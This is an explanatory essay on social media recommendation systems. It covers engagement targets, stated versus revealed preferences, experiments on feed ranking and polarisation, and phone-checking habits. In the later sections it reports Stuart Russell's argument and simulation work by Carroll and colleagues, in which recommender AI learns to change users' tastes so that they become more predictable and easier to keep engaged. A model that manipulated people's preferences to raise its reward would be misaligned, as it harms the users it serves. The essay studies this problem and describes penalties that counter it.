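YouTube changed its main target in 2012 from clicks to watch time. Targeting clicks had rewarded videos with misleading titles and thumbnails, which viewers opened and soon abandoned. Watch time is harder to increase through trickery, but targeting it favours whatever keeps people watching, for good reasons or bad. In 2018 Facebook gave more weight to comments and other exchanges between friends and family, which it called "meaningful social interactions", and less to passive viewing.

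Twitter's 2023 formula looked similar. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP, quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who worked out that a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. That made a reply worth 54 likes, compared with ten likes in August 2026. A reply that the tweet's author answered was worth 75 retweets, or 150 likes.

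These numbers go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had already changed its 2023 weights once since publishing them. In December 2026 Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with an AI's help, posted the latest changes in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and the weight for a like had risen to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell slightly relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to about 79 times, although Mick presents the change as a heavier penalty.

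TikTok has disclosed less. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites a December 2021 report that TikTok's system predicted how long a user would watch each video and whether they would like it or comment. Viewing time gives the system information even about people who never press a button.

Researchers told Engadget that the recommendation code X released in January 2026 was of little use for understanding how the platform works. The August release added the weights and the model's training code, but it came with synthetic data, so outsiders can check the formula but cannot see what it shows to real people.

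### The argument from behaviour

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that people's choices show what they want. Applying this idea to feeds means assuming that people choose what serves them, that likes, replies and viewing time track those choices, and that these measures still track them when a company uses powerful software to increase engagement.

There are good reasons to treat engagement as evidence of what people want. Watching a video takes up time, whereas people can tell a survey they love documentaries without watching any. Behaviour also reveals tastes that people would struggle to describe, and platforms have far more data on behaviour than on opinions. A company that ignored what its users did and relied on its own idea of what was good for them would probably serve many of them worse.

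Still, each assumption can fail. A person may watch something they would rather not have started. A reply may express anger at a post rather than a wish to see more like it. Once a reaction brings posts a wider audience, authors learn to provoke it. X seems to have run into this problem with replies. Mick reports that in November 2026 it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, as Mick reports it, predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's score. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, but X would have no reason to write it if replies always showed what people wanted to read.

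### When more viewing means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what happens when people don't always choose what serves them. In their example, a party host refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have wanted more crisps, or may have hoped that someone would take the bowl away. The host could more safely refill a bowl of salad. Like the host, the platform in their model tries to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

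The model divides the user into a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and benefits from what it sees until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can object. Four quantities determine the result:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
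- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self take another, which the researchers call "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items, and the impulsive self then adds *p*/(1 − *p*) more. Each wanted item brings a gain of *v* − *W*. Each extra item costs *W*, because the user gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. This gives two formulas:

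session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected net benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose that *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9. The user then wants ten items, each worth half a unit more than the alternative. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish. The last row shows what happens if it becomes more satisfying instead, so that the user wants 14 items.

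| Content | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (*p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Slightly moreish (*p* = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish (*p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| At the limit (*p* = 0.83) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Beyond the limit (*p* = 0.9) | 10 | 9 if the user came | 0 | 0, because the user stays away |
| Not moreish, longer-lasting interest | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

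Two of these rows have sessions of 14 items, but the user gains seven units in one and only one unit in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its content harder to stop watching, sessions will lengthen steadily to 15 items, at which point the user is no better off than without the app. If it then goes one step further, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

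The table assumes that content can become more moreish without becoming any better. But gripping content is often more enjoyable too, in which case viewing and benefit rise together at first and then diverge. The researchers prove that maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They also identify a failure that doesn't involve impulse, in which a long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching longer than one short video that answers the question, but give less value per minute.

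This result is theoretical, and the researchers did not measure moreishness on any platform. They count the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones, which is reasonable but debatable, since people who regret an evening of silly videos may be too hard on themselves. In the model, the reflective self also fully controls whether to open the app. People who open it out of habit lose that control, which is their main protection.

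Surveys can help show whether engagement on a platform reflects what its users want. If users report more satisfaction after longer sessions, engagement is probably a fair guide. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very hard to stop consuming. A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed.

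### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues used real Twitter feeds to compare engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them, while hiding the tweets from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

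The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it shows the latest tweets from accounts a person has chosen to follow. Someone who follows angry columnists will see angry tweets in either feed, but if their ranked feed is angrier, their choice of accounts alone can't explain the difference. The table shows the ranked feed's effect compared with the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking (standard deviations) |
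|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Authors' hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

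Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A later experiment on X, which Nature Asia summarises, also found that the ranked feed raised engagement. So for political tweets, the ranked feed kept people on the platform with tweets they said they wanted less than the latest posts from accounts they followed.

Over all tweets, people slightly preferred the ranked feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But if people's reactions were a good measure of what they want, we would expect software that predicts each user's reactions in detail to beat an unranked feed by far more.

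The researchers had preregistered the main comparisons, and GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' tone and politics gave similar results to the participants' own ratings. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. Participants also had to consider every tweet, whereas they would normally have scrolled past many. Some may have denied wanting to see political fights because it seemed unflattering, which would widen the gap between what they said and what they wanted.

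X has since rebuilt its system, but a newer study found a related problem. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in the users' feeds (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. Epstein's team attributes this to people engaging more with content they disagree with. Such a clash is weaker evidence about what people want than asking them directly, because a pacifist, for example, may have good reasons to read about arms sales.

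### Buttons, surveys and return visits

In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta concedes that models trained only on engagement tend to favour short-term value over users' true interests. The industry says its systems now use better signals in addition to engagement.

The simplest of these is a button for flagging unwanted content. Facebook announced a "Not Interested" button along with changes to its Reels video feed in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the heavy weight Twitter gave to such feedback, because it lets users improve their feeds with a little effort. But few people make that effort. The button also depends on the reflective self stepping in when, in Kleinberg's model, the impulsive self is already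 moving on to the next video.

Each day, Meta asks a random selection of Reels users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. The answers showed that only 48.3% of the matches identified by its earlier rules for inferring interests were correct. Meta then trained a small model to predict how any user would rate any video, which raised that figure to 63.2%. Meta now uses these predictions alongside its engagement predictions to rank videos, giving some a modest boost and demoting others.

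In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. This suggests that Meta can improve matches and engagement on Reels at the same time. But Meta judged the new ranking partly by the same survey that the model had learned to predict. The survey also measured whether videos matched viewers' interests, not whether viewers were glad to have watched them, so someone could honestly give five out of five to videos they couldn't stop watching.

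Many platforms also aim for retention, which is whether users keep coming back over weeks or months. Kleinberg's model gives some support for treating retention as a sign of what people want, because people in the model return only if they expect a visit to be worthwhile. But a return in that model shows only that the benefit isn't negative, and the platform that maximises viewing reduces the benefit to zero without losing its user. People who return out of habit may not have considered the benefit at all.

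In practice, retention targets can look much like engagement targets. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a change to Pinterest's recommendation ranking that was meant to bring users back to images they had saved. The paper reports that the change raised the number of active users by 0.1% and time in the app by 0.39%. Gains of that size are valuable to a company with a huge audience, but neither figure measures whether people were pleased to have spent the time.

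Data linking survey responses to retention would be better evidence, but the companies hold most of it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what staff at several platforms were willing to share. Multiple platforms had at least one model of survey responses whose predictions correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys had shown no such link, and results varied with the wording of the question and the definition of retention. The researchers knew of no clear public evidence on the link. If it is real, companies have a commercial reason to respect users' stated wishes, but only to the extent that doing so brings users back.

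### Ranking by what people say they want

A more direct remedy would be to rank posts by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. These tweets expressed less anger and partisanship, and more happiness, than those in Twitter's ranking.

It was also more one-sided. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People seem to object more readily to abuse when it targets their own side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without this increase in one-sidedness. However, each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by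 the engagement ranking, and these may have included few civil posts from opponents.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults had arranged themselves with an engagement-maximising order of the same items. The participants' feeds resembled that order less than random feeds did, which means that participants tended to rank the most engaging items lower. Their feeds still contained about as much material from across the political divide as the engagement-maximising feeds, and they put more trustworthy items near the top. Participants had said they wanted to see diverse political views, but 30% of those interviewed were political independents, who may find that easier than committed partisans do.

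People may also find it hard to say what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested two ways of helping them. When an interview drew out their wishes, participants preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. When they set out their wishes manually using a structured method, the split was 33% to 28%, which may be due to chance. A settings page with sliders might therefore achieve little, even if the software followed it exactly. Participants sometimes preferred the baseline even after an interview, so stated preferences are an imperfect guide too.

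Most of these tests are limited to rearranging posts that someone else has already selected. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), for instance, people chose the values by which software reordered posts from their own "For You" feeds. Those posts already suit the user's interests to some degree, which keeps the comparison realistic. But a browser extension that reorders a feed can't retrieve posts that X's engagement model never selected, so only the platform could test a feed that also selected posts according to users' stated wishes.

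## Whether feeds change what people believe and want

People who look at a feed every day may come to believe what it shows them, and to want it. Comparing a feed with what its users say they want doesn't account for this, because it treats their wishes as fixed.

Discussions of how feeds affect people often merge three claims. The selection claim is that feeds show people more of what they already like. The opinion claim is that feeds change what people think, for example about immigration or the other party. The taste claim is that feeds change what people enjoy, so that their attention becomes easier to hold. Suppose a man's feed is full of videos about guns. He may always have liked these videos, they may have turned him against gun control, or he may have preferred cookery videos until the feed kept offering him videos about guns. His viewing history could look the same in all three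 cases, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart.

### How much ranking adds to people's own choices

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, analysed data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States. In the summer of 2020, the median user got 50.4% of their feed from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from their own side. Political content made up about 7% of the median user's feed.

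Most of this slant seems to come from the people and pages users had connected with, because it was nearly as strong in feeds without ranking. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises an experiment in which like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of ranked Facebook feeds and 48.1% of chronological ones. The ranked feeds also contained slightly more from the other side (20.7%, compared with 18.7%). So the selection claim is true of Facebook, but ranking added only a few percentage points to the like-minded share.

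### Turning off Facebook's ranking

That experiment was part of a project in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics during the 2020 presidential election. Meta could not censor the findings, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the academics' independence.

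From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. They spent much less time on the platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the amount of uncivil content they saw fell by almost half, but the amount from untrustworthy sources rose by over two-thirds. Their dislike of the other party, positions on issues, knowledge of the news and turnout did not measurably change.

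Nyhan and colleagues tested a narrower change over the same three months. For some of their 23,377 participants, they cut like-minded sources' share of content from 53.7% to 36.2%. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Those participants engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the cut.

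Critics later challenged the chronological-feed experiment because Meta had changed the ranked feed during the study. Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Using a separate dataset, they estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

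Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and were in place throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This is an upper limit on the correction because the drop began about six weeks into the experiment, and it is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

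The criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, although that finding must now be read as a comparison between a chronological feed and a ranked feed with unusually little misinformation. Outsiders still don't know when most of the 63 measures took effect.

### Turning on X's ranking

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which allowed researchers to run an experiment without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 24% had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure both the effect of switching ranking on for these users and the effect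 of switching it off for the rest.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on (percentage points) | Ranking switched off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
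| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the right-hand column are. Switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Party loyalty and feelings about the two parties did not change in either group.

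The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%) and fewer posts from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). People who were new to it also began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues think switching ranking off does so little because long-time users of the ranked feed have already followed the accounts it showed them, and those accounts' posts also appear in the chronological feed.

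This explanation is plausible but not proven. The people in the middle column had actively chosen a chronological feed, and they were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast between the two groups, but people who want control over their feed may also react differently to losing it. The data on followed accounts cover only about half the participants. The political direction of the effect may also be specific to X in 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought it.

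### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, kept X's ranked feed but changed the position of hostile political posts. Their browser extension sent each political post to a language model, which checked it for eight traits, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the traits counted as hostile, and these posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

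The experiment involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. After three days of normal use, the extension changed their feeds for a week, moving hostile posts far down for one group and adding more for another. Each group had a separate control group whose feed was unaltered. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

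People shown fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people shown more were 2.5 degrees colder. The published version in *Science* (2025) also reports shifts of about two degrees, according to Northeastern University. The researchers compare each shift to roughly three years' growth in American partisan hostility. This comparison makes the shifts sound dramatic only because that hostility has grown by less than one degree a year.

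Both estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, while the second saw only 23% more, so one might have expected a much larger effect in the first. Participants also felt about 5 points out of 100 angrier or less angry while scrolling, depending on their group, but this difference had gone by the final survey. The change in warmth may have faded later too, but the researchers did not contact participants again to find out.

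The 2024 preprint reports no significant change in likes, reposts or time on X. If that result holds, platforms could make feeds less hostile without losing much engagement. But a company with hundreds of millions of users would care about losses too small for this experiment to detect.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Public worry about YouTube has centred on the "filter bubble", in which recommendations resemble what a person has already watched, and the "rabbit hole", in which they also become more extreme. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested both in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), using a site that imitated YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. Across four experiments, 8,883 Americans watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

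In the three filter-bubble experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from four recommendations. The balanced system recommended two videos from each side, while the slanted system recommended three that agreed with the last video and one that didn't. The slanted system changed what people watched but had hardly any effect on their opinions. In one experiment it moved conservatives by 0.03 and some moderates by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other comparisons of policy attitudes showed no significant effect.

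The researchers could have detected most effects larger than 0.02 to 0.04, so this is a fairly precise null result. But the change they tested was small. The slanted system raised the like-minded share of the videos people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, or about a quarter to a half of one extra video per person over four choices.

The rabbit-hole experiment was a stronger test, because participants had to watch a fixed sequence. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed the same. The side the videos took did affect moderates, so the videos could persuade people. But sessions averaged 23 minutes, and the main worry about YouTube is its effect over months or years.

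### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the difference between the studies' results probably comes from what the researchers changed. A chronological feed on Facebook reduced incivility but increased unreliable content, and these effects may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues targeted only the posts they thought most likely to make people dislike the other party, and measured that dislike. X's own ranking shifted the feed to the right, and moved opinions on current events in the same direction. Studies that measure only polarisation can miss such a shift, because the gap between two groups stays the same if both move equally far to the right.

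The length of the experiment explains much less. The three-month experiments on Facebook found no effect, while a one-week experiment on X changed people's feelings. How long people had used a ranked feed beforehand may matter more. Most Facebook users had used one for years, and three months without ranking probably didn't remove the friends, groups and habits they had acquired.

If that is right, switching a feed off doesn't show what switching it on did. Studies in which people leave a platform provide some evidence for this, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, quitting before the 2020 election reduced support for Trump, though not by enough to meet the researchers' preregistered threshold. The best test would randomly assign new users to a ranked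 or chronological feed on the day they join, before they have followed anyone.

Switching on X's ranking had about a third of the effect of one open chatbot conversation about universal basic income, if standard deviations on such different questions are comparable. However, X's users already open the app on their own.

### The argument that systems learn to change their users

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a theoretical argument that feeds change people's tastes. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes it from his book *Human Compatible*. Russell argues that software designed to maximise clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to offer people what they like, because predictable users are easier to serve. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable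 in what they click.

The argument has three premises:

1. A system rewarded for long-run engagement can earn more by changing its users' tastes than by serving the tastes they have.
2. Its training lets it discover this.
3. Nothing in its reward counts against doing it.

If all three hold, the system will tend to change its users, even if no engineer intended it and the software has no concept of their tastes. Russell made a similar point in his BBC Reith Lectures, according to Computing's *Social media*, describing the user's mind as the environment that such software learns to alter.

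*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to accept the first premise: there may be more content for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste may produce more engagement than a mild one. The third premise describes ordinary engagement measures well. If a system replaced someone's tastes and they kept clicking, those measures would record a success.

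### Next clicks and long horizons

The second premise depends on how engineers train the system. A myopic system, such as one that predicts the next click, chooses whatever is likely to get the best immediate reaction. A system trained by reinforcement learning tries out actions, observes the rewards that follow, and learns which sequences of actions bring the largest total reward over time.

Suppose a user has a 50% chance of clicking on a documentary and a 40% chance of clicking on a video about a celebrity feud. Suppose also that one feud video gives them a taste for the genre, so that they click on later ones 80% of the time. Over ten recommendations, the expected number of clicks is:

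documentaries only: 10 × 0.5 = 5

feud videos only: 0.4 + (9 × 0.8) = 7.6

The myopic system recommends the documentary every time, because a 50% chance of a click is higher than a 40% chance. A system trained on total clicks can learn to accept a lower chance on the first recommendation when that leads to more clicks overall. It can do this without representing the user's tastes, as long as it learns which sequence produces more clicks.

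X's published formula, which scores each post by the user's predicted reactions, looks closer to the myopic kind. But Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere in which reinforcement learning improved the real-world performance of recommendation systems, so the second premise is realistic for some systems.

Myopic systems can also change tastes by repeating whatever got a click. When engineers test many versions of a myopic system and keep the ones that bring people back months later, they are selecting for long-run engagement, so the company as a whole may behave a little like the long-horizon learner, only more slowly.

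### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues wanted to predict such changes before a company released a new system, and to train systems that avoid them. They tested their approach on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly.

The simulation represents each user's tastes and each item as arrows. The closer an item's arrow is in direction to the user's, the more engagement the item produces. At every step, the user picks one of the items on offer, and their tastes then drift towards ones they expect the system to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, which created an incentive for the system to push people towards those tastes.

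They then had to decide which changes were acceptable, since people's tastes also change without any help from software. They used two reference points. One was the user's initial tastes. The other was the tastes the user would have developed if the system had recommended items at random, which the researchers call "natural" shifts. The penalised systems maximised the sum of three quantities:

objective = engagement judged by current tastes + engagement judged by initial tastes + engagement judged by natural tastes

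A system can score well on the first term by changing the user's tastes, but to score well on all three it must recommend items the user would also have enjoyed without that change. The table shows results for systems trained with full knowledge of how the simulated users' tastes changed.

| System | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
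| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but users would have got nothing from the items they ended up choosing if their tastes had not changed. The myopic system changed tastes in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, reinforcement learning kept users much closer to both reference points.

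With this penalty, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Engagement was lower than even the ordinary myopic system achieved, so few companies would adopt the penalty voluntarily, at least at this strength.

A real company would also have to infer users' tastes from their behaviour, so the researchers trained a second model to do this from 7,500 simulated choice histories and used it to stand in for users during training. The penalty still raised the total from 3.36 to 15.52, and engagement fell by only 14%.

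The simulation shows that the argument is coherent and that a penalty can work, but not how often the problem arises, because the researchers deliberately built a world in which changing users benefits the system. The reference points are also crude. Judging a system by users' initial tastes penalises it for introducing someone to jazz, and a feed of random videos is a strange model of life without recommendations.

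### Evidence from real platforms

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. To demonstrate Russell's mechanism on a real platform, researchers would need evidence that a system changed people's tastes, that the new tastes were easier to serve, and that training favoured the change for that reason.

In the experiment on X, people exposed to the ranked feed chose to follow different accounts, which would have affected what they saw even after they left the feed. Their engagement also rose by 0.14 standard deviations, but a ranked feed can raise engagement without changing anyone's tastes. Nothing in the experiment suggests that X's system promoted activists because their followers would later be easier to keep engaged. A system that only predicts which post a user will like next could have had the same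 effect.

Evidence from YouTube counts against the idea that recommendation systems push everyone towards extremes. When Liu and colleagues analysed real recommendations, extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones. They also describe two studies that used automated accounts in place of people. In one, recommendations became slightly more extreme as the accounts followed them. In the other, an account's extremist history quickly stopped affecting its recommendations once it switched to moderate videos. These studies measured what YouTube offered, not what people came to enjoy, and YouTube had changed its system in 2019, so earlier versions may have been worse.

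A platform could test the taste claim directly by randomly assigning users to a myopic or a long-horizon system for several months, then giving everyone the same varied feed and comparing what they choose.

### Users who adapt, leave or get bored

One objection to Russell's argument is that real people are less passive than the simulated users, who had to choose something at every step and could never leave. Real people get tired of seeing the same thing, block accounts, and can switch to other apps. In one of the YouTube experiments, moderates who had to start with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less if the recommendations after it were slanted than if they were balanced.

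This limits which changes in people's tastes would increase engagement. If people get bored, those with narrow tastes may be harder to keep engaged over a year than those with broad ones, and a system trained on long-run engagement would then learn not to narrow people's tastes. Its training would also penalise driving people away more than training on short-run engagement would.

But adaptation can also reinforce a feed's effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* notes that creators adapt as well as users, and that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Users who tire of one angry politician may therefore find that others have become similarly uncivil.

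Being able to leave a feed also gives people little protection against a gradual change in their tastes. People quit when a feed doesn't suit their current tastes, but if their tastes have changed along with the feed, it will still suit them.

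## Why people keep checking their phones

People often pick up their phones without wanting to see anything in particular. Researchers have attributed this behaviour to habit, unpredictable rewards, urges that persist after checking stops being enjoyable, boredom, fear of missing out, and the need to keep track of other people. A single check may have several of these causes.

### Cue, action and reward

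A habit begins as an ordinary choice. Someone waiting for a bus (the cue) looks at their phone (the action) and finds a message from a friend (the reward), which makes them more likely to look again at the next bus stop. After enough repetitions, the bus stop alone prompts the action, even on days when no friend is likely to write. Koban (2025), in *When Digital Connectivity Drivers Meet Digital Disconnection*, points out that a habit can outlast the reward that created it, and can continue even when it does slightly more harm than good.

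Oulasvirta, Rattenbury and colleagues (2011), in *Habits make smartphone use more pervasive*, looked for checking habits in records of phone use. In 2009 they logged the phones of 136 Americans, typically for 52 days, and compared them with earlier logs from 160 laptop users. As a rough measure of habitual checking, they counted sessions that lasted under 30 seconds, came at least ten minutes after the previous session, and were spent mostly in applications with something new to see. Phone users had 3.4 such sessions a day, compared with 0.4 for laptop users.

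That is only about a tenth of a typical phone user's 34 daily sessions. The measure misses checks that follow each other closely or turn into longer sessions. It also includes some deliberate use, since looking up an address can take twenty seconds too.

The same researchers reanalysed a field experiment from 2004 and 2005 that had made checking more rewarding. After a period of normal use, nine people got live information in their phone's contact book, such as which district a contact was in and whether friends were nearby. Brief looks at the phone rose from 5.4 to 12.1 per person per day. Use of other applications rose from 9.7 to 16.0 times a day, which suggests that a quick check often leads to something else. But the analysis had no separate control group, and people who check deliberately rather than out of habit would also check more when there is more to find. A better way to test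 for habit would be to remove the live information and measure how long the extra checking continued.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *The habitual characteristic of smart phone use under relevant cues*, tested the effect of a cue more directly. They asked Chinese students to study for an hour in a library room with their phones on silent, either on the desk or in a bag or pocket. The 60 students in the analysis were free to use their phones. As a group, those with a phone on the desk unlocked it and immediately turned it off again 18 times, compared with once in the other group. They also spent nearly six times as long using their phones (a total of 9,003 seconds, compared with 1,550).

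In a second session, the researchers asked some students to try not to use their phones. The request reduced the time they spent on their phones but had no clear effect on brief unlocks, as one would expect if those unlocks were automatic. The counts were very small, though, and the students worked in groups of five to seven, so one person's phone use may have set off another's. A phone in a bag is also both out of sight and harder to reach, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

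### Most checks begin without a buzz

For *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?*, Heitmayer had 37 people aged 21 to 29, mostly in London, wear small cameras at eye level as they went about their lives. The 200 hours of video contained 1,130 phone interactions. Participants started 89% of these without a notification, although people often blame notifications for their checking. Half of the interactions lasted 23 seconds or less. One in six was only a look at the lock screen, which took about five seconds. On average, five minutes passed between one interaction and the next.

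Most of these phones were on silent or out of earshot, so the 89% figure shows that people keep checking their phones without alerts, but not that alerts have little effect. When people noticed a notification, they nearly always stopped what they were doing to look at it.

A check that starts without a notification isn't necessarily a habit either, because the person may have decided to look. The interviews are more informative about habit. Participants watched their own recordings with a researcher, and several could not remember picking up the phone. One described picking it up for a reason, going through WhatsApp, email and Instagram in the usual order, and only then remembering that they had meant to check the weather. Almost all participants sometimes unlocked the phone, opened and closed a few apps, and put it away without having done anything.

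What triggers these checks is less clear. In a two-week diary study of twelve Finnish students, Oulasvirta and colleagues found that frequent uses of an application were closely tied to particular situations. On average, 1.35 situations, such as a lecture or a bus ride, accounted for at least half of the occasions. In Heitmayer's recordings, however, the time between checks did not differ detectably between places.

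Perhaps place influences which app people open, while the urge to check the phone comes from something they take everywhere, such as the phone itself or a sense that they haven't looked at it in a while. But the analysis used recordings from only 34 people, and the difference between work and other places fell just short of statistical significance, so a larger study might find that place does matter.

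### Rewards that come unpredictably

The best-known explanation for compulsive checking comes from experiments on animals. From the 1930s the psychologist B. F. Skinner put rats and pigeons in boxes with a lever or disc they could press for food. Psychologists call the rule for which presses earn food a reinforcement schedule. Food depends on the number of presses in a ratio schedule and on how much time has passed in an interval schedule.

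| Schedule | Which press brings food | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every tenth | Fast pressing, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | Every tenth on average, unpredictably | Fast, steady pressing |
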